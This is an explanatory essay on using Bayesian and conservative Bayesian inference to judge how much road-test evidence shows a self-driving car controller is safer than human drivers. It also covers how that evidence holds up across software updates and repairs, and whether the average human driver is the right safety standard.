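A safety case combines different kinds of evidence, but it doesn't by itself give a numerical level of confidence. Bayesian inference can give one if somebody states how confident they were before the road tests.

Suppose that a car either has no fatal faults at all or causes deaths at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let θ be the initial confidence that it has no fatal faults. A faultless car always completes n miles without causing a death, while a faulty one does so with probability e^(−λn), where λ is its death rate per mile. After a clean run, the confidence becomes

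θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)).

For 100 million miles, e^(−λn) is about 0.34, so a faulty car would have had a one-in-three chance of passing by luck.

| Confidence before driving | After 100 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 472 million |
| 50% | 75% | 270 million |
| 90% | 96% | 69 million |

A tester who starts out 50% confident that the controller is safe still needs nearly all of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior, while one who starts at 90% needs a quarter of them.

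The figures in the table assume exactly two possibilities, although a faulty car could have any death rate. They are still the worst case for the claim that the car is safer than human drivers, as conservative Bayesian inference shows. In this method, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed and applied to self-driving cars, assessors state only the confidence they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions about everything else. For this claim, the least favourable faulty car is one that only just fails to be safer than human drivers, because a more dangerous car would probably have caused a death during the test.

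The worst case changes with the claim. Suppose that a regulator asks how likely the car is to cause a death if it now drives the same distance again. Let z be the chance that a faulty car survives the first n miles. The chance of a fatal failure in the next n is

(1 − θ)z(1 − z) / (θ + (1 − θ)z).

If the tester starts out 50% confident that the car has no deadly fault (θ = 50%), the risk of a death in the next n miles, after n miles without one, is never more than about 17%, whatever the faulty car's death rate. If θ is 90%, the limit is 2.6%. Faults of intermediate danger add most to this risk, because very dangerous ones would have shown up already and very rare ones probably won't show up in the next n miles either. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, where the tester starts with no opinion, the risk is 50%. Even moderate initial confidence therefore supports a cautious release in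 which the fleet's total mileage doubles at each stage, provided that neither the car nor its surroundings change.

### Where the prior comes from

The table makes it tempting to start at 90% confidence. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) explain both the attraction and the difficulty in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, using the example of a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. If the system fails on average once in a billion trips, it has a 5% chance of completing all three billion trips without a failure. If engineers are 90% confident that it has no relevant faults, that chance is at least 90%. They conclude that moderate confidence that a system has no relevant faults can be worth more than a very low failure rate.

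Bertolino and Strigini also say that such trust is very hard to earn. It is plausible for an extremely simple program that engineers have checked with great care, or for one narrow kind of failure that a proof rules out. But people sometimes prove the wrong thing, so engineers would want to know how often similar proofs for similar programs missed a fault. Bertolino and Strigini found that almost nobody collected those figures.

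Jackson and colleagues' 32-line guard might qualify, at least for faults in its code. A network that drives from camera images in an open environment doesn't seem to. Its developers could instead appeal to their past record. If their eight earlier controllers had no fatal faults, a simple calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely would give the ninth a 90% chance of having none, or (8 + 1)/(8 + 2). But to know that the earlier eight had no fatal faults, the developers would have needed to drive each of them hundreds of millions of miles.

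Another objection to a prior for perfection is that it falls to zero if the car causes a single death. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues therefore also work with a weaker belief, that the failure rate is probably below some small target. They find that prior knowledge helps a great deal if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety before road testing. The dispute is over what counts as strong grounds. A manufacturer may include simulation results, proofs and staged tests, while a sceptic points out that all of them could share the same blind spot. The formula can't settle this, but it does show how much of the final confidence came from road testing and how much from the manufacturer's prior belief.

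### What survives a software update

All of this assumes that the driving software stays fixed, but it changes constantly. On a strict view, a retrained network is a new system, because a network that has learned to handle closed ramps may have become worse at something else, and nobody can tell from its weights. The mileage count would then restart with each release. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month and gets a new version every month would never collect more than about 6% of the 275 million miles each version needs.

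Companies pool miles across releases, as Waymo does in its crash comparison. A pooled record is good evidence about the developer, because it shows that a series of releases was safe on average, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose nine releases each cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the tenth causes 5. If all ten drive equally far, the pooled rate is 0.95, which is still below the human rate, even though the current release is more than four times as dangerous as a human driver.

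A middle position is to carry the old evidence forward, discounted for the chance that the update made the controller worse. If engineers are 99% confident that each update does no harm, and the risks are independent, they can be about 90% confident (0.99¹⁰) that none of ten updates did harm. They need evidence for the 99%, such as simulated comparisons between the two versions or a trial on a small part of the fleet. Such a trial catches only common faults. A hundred robotaxis that each drive 140 miles a day cover about 200,000 miles in two weeks, so the chance that they meet a fault that appears once in a million miles is less than one in five.

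An update that follows a failure is harder to assess, because the failure is evidence about the system. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence. If testers start with no opinion about the software's reliability, meeting that target takes 4,602 demands without a failure. When a test fails, engineers repair the fault, and one proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. This seems cautious because it doesn't count earlier successes.

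Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test from zero after each repair can be too lenient. It also ignores earlier failures, so a program given enough attempts will eventually pass even if nobody repairs anything. Under their rule, the total number of demands depends on how many failures have occurred: 4,602 with none, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program must complete another 5,635 without failing. If it comes on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 are enough.

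They prefer a stricter version, in which the target is the probability of handling some number of future demands without failure. A regulator might want 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be handled without failure. The initial test is the same length, but after any failure, however late, the next test is longer than the original.

The rule based on a maximum failure rate also applies to cars. With the human death rate as the maximum and 95% confidence, it requires 275 million miles without a death, the same figure Kalra and Paddock found, or about 435 million miles with one. A car that causes a death after 100 million miles would need another 335 million miles without a death after the repair.

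The rules don't treat the repair as reducing the risk, since nobody knows how much of the risk came from the fault. But they also assume that the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad fix could make a program arbitrarily worse, and that they had no model for this. The omission matters more for a neural network than for reactor software, where an engineer can at least see which lines have changed.

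### Whether human drivers are the right standard

Supporters of early release point out that nobody proves a human driver safe. An eighteen-year-old gets a licence after a short test on a few local streets. If regulators demand far more evidence for a car that would already be safer than a human driver, people die during the delay in crashes the car would have prevented. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so if cars that are 20% safer took over a tenth of the driving, they would prevent roughly 800 deaths a year.

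Passing a driving test is weaker evidence of safety for a learned controller than for a person. A short test is enough for a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about people in general. Someone who can park and merge will also recognise a lorry lying on its side, though no examiner checks this. A network that passes the same test may not recognise the lorry, and the test result would not show that.

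The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. The UN rules instead require a controller to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. That is closer to what passengers probably expect, but nobody knows the crash rate for such drivers, and two manufacturers could choose very different rates.

A fleet also differs from human drivers because its cars share one controller, so they all have the same faults. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over one such fault, which involved construction zones. A person's dangerous habit endangers only the people around one car. But a shared controller is also easier to repair, since one update can reach every car, while a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

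A shared fault also makes a good record less informative. Suppose two fleets each cause one death a year on average. In the first, deaths occur independently, while the second has a shared fault with a 1% chance each year of killing 100 people in a single day, perhaps when a rare kind of storm reaches a city. A year without a death tells a regulator something about the first fleet, which had a 63% chance of causing at least one. The second fleet had a 99% chance of a clean year, so the regulator learns very little from its record about how many people the storm would kill.
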